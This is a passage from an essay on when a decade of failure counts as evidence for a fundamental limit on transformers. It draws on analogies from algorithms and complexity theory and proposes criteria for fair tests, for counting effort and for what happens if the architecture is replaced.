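People were right that there was a limit on how fast the Fourier transform could be computed, but they misjudged what it was. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof of the new bound. The result for 3SAT refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that theorists had used to argue that many other problems are hard. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, gives the new running time as roughly exp(*n*/√(log *n*)). With a million variables, that divides the exponent by only about four, and it doesn't threaten P ≠ NP.

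Experts made the opposite mistake about multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that two *n* × *n* matrices could be multiplied in close to *n*² steps, despite decades of failure to find such a method. Here the failure did reflect a real limit. The proportions in the table mean little because Aaronson writes about the most striking results, but fifty years of failure were clearly compatible with either answer.

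### Conditions for a persuasive decade

The comparison between P ≠ NP and multiplication suggests that failure to overcome a limit is good evidence for it only if people have made a real effort and tried different things. A hundred independent attempts that each have a 1% chance of success will all fail only 37% of the time. If all hundred rely on the same idea, and that idea has a 1% chance of working, they will all fail 99% of the time, so we learn almost nothing from their failure. The column that introduces Gasarch's *The Second P =? NP Poll* (2012) includes advice, attributed to the computer scientist John Hopcroft, that people who spend the week trying to prove P ≠ NP should spend Friday afternoon trying to prove P = NP. Researchers who believe in a limit on transformers could likewise spend some of their time trying to overcome it.

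Sceptics and their critics also need to agree in advance on what would count as success. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name now a capability that would change their mind if a model showed it. Around 2021, he had been fairly sure, wrongly, that a system trained to predict the next token could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Some criteria are too vague to use. Carlini notes that the claim that language models can't produce new knowledge is hard to state formally, because new knowledge usually comes from applying old ideas to different problems.

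A usable test might specify 50 tasks with known rules, transformers with public weights, and training examples of up to 100 steps. To pass, a model would have to solve 99% of problems that take 1,000 steps. It could write out its reasoning but not run programs. Researchers could keep the test problems secret and generate new ones each year. If no model passed by 2036, there would be little room to dispute the failure itself, though people could still disagree about what it meant.

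The record should also have stopped improving. Within a few years, transformers went from failing at 20-digit addition to adding 100-digit and then 200-digit numbers. While results keep improving like that, the fact that nobody has reached 1,000 digits is weak evidence that nobody can. A record that has leveled off is better evidence, but it may still fall short of the true limit. The best known exponent for multiplying matrices fell from 2.81 in 1969 to about 2.38 by 1990 and then barely moved for over 30 years, but the true minimum was 2.25.

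A limit can persist simply because it is easy to work around. Language models have barely improved at Dai and Fan's counting test, for example, but a company has little reason to spend millions of dollars teaching a network to count letters when one line of code can do it. Companies have an enormous incentive to make their systems reason well about unfamiliar problems, whether the network or the surrounding software does the work. A decade without progress would be most persuasive for a task that matters commercially and that no tool makes easy.

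### Counting effort instead of years

Years are a poor measure of effort when the amount of research changes quickly. If effort doubled every year, the tenth year would contain slightly more than the previous nine combined. It would be better to let *n* in the formula be the number of serious, independent attempts, and *p* the chance that each one succeeds.

AI makes this more important because it can attempt many problems quickly. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, most of which it described as full solutions. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. If the model spent a similar time on the others, we learn only that it failed to solve about 3,600 problems in roughly three hours each.

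One system's failure is also weak evidence about what another can do. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture in 2009 about which calculations quantum computers can speed up. Aaronson was surprised not to find it among the October results and assumed OpenAI had tried it. In early November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the conjecture, which it had obtained with an internal Claude model.

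Gasarch asks whether ten years of failure by AI would show that known techniques can't solve a mathematical problem, and answers "Probably not". AI may never make every connection between different parts of mathematics, and companies may stop working on such problems because mathematicians are a small market. The same caution applies to limits on transformers. A million copies of one model may share a blind spot, so they should count as far fewer than a million attempts.

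Failure is also harder to interpret when AI systems study their own limits, because most of them are probably transformers. If today's transformers are poor at problems unlike their training data, they will also be poor at inventing an unfamiliar training method that would fix this, so their failure to find one would be unsurprising whether or not it exists. Success would be much more informative than failure. While the limit is in doubt, attempts by people remain a valuable check.

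### When the ten years begin

A decade counted from the introduction of the transformer would end in 2027. For most claims, that count would start too early, because researchers can't try to overcome a limit before someone has described it. Kraus and colleagues proved their barrier in 2026, so its decade would run until 2036. Earlier failures at the same tasks are still some evidence, but fewer people were working on those tasks, and with less computing power.

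Counting the years before a claim was made also makes it easy to choose the claim because it has survived. Suppose there are 20 tasks that transformers can't yet do but eventually could, each with a 20% chance of being solved in any given year. After ten years, about two will remain unsolved by chance, and there is a 90% chance that at least one will. A sceptic who then claims that one of these is the fundamental limit can't use the past ten years as evidence without also counting the tasks that were solved.

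For the same reason, we should start counting the years again when someone narrows a claim after a model succeeds. A person who said in 2024 that language models can't prove important new theorems, and who says in 2026 that these models can't invent new concepts, has made a new claim. It may be true, but it hasn't stood for two years.

### If researchers replace the transformer

Researchers might get past a limit on transformers by replacing the transformer with a different architecture. Carlini compares language models to early computers, which used vacuum tubes. It is still physically impossible to fit a million tubes into a square inch, but this stopped limiting computers after engineers invented the transistor.

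A new design that reasoned well where transformers fail would likewise leave a claim about transformers intact, and might strengthen it. It would refute a claim about AI in general, or one like Landgrebe and Smith's about every system that learns statistically from data. Many people care about the limits of transformers mainly because they want to know how far AI will go, and for them a replacement would settle the matter in practice.

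Some designs are hard to classify, such as looped transformers or transformers with an added recurrent memory. Nobody can settle these cases fairly once the results are in, because each side will prefer the definition that suits it. One reasonable rule would be to write down the relevant theorem's assumptions in advance and count any design that satisfies them as a transformer. A design that breaks an assumption would then show how to avoid the limit without refuting the theorem.

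Evidence would also mostly stop accumulating if another design replaced the transformer. If most researchers switched after four years, the remaining six years would contain few attempts to improve transformers. In the simple calculation, four years of failure raise the probability of a fundamental limit from 20% to only 38%, and it would stay near there however long the transformer then went unimproved. The researchers' reasons for switching might add some evidence. It would support the sceptic if they switched because nothing they tried on transformers had worked, but they might also switch because the new design was cheaper to run.
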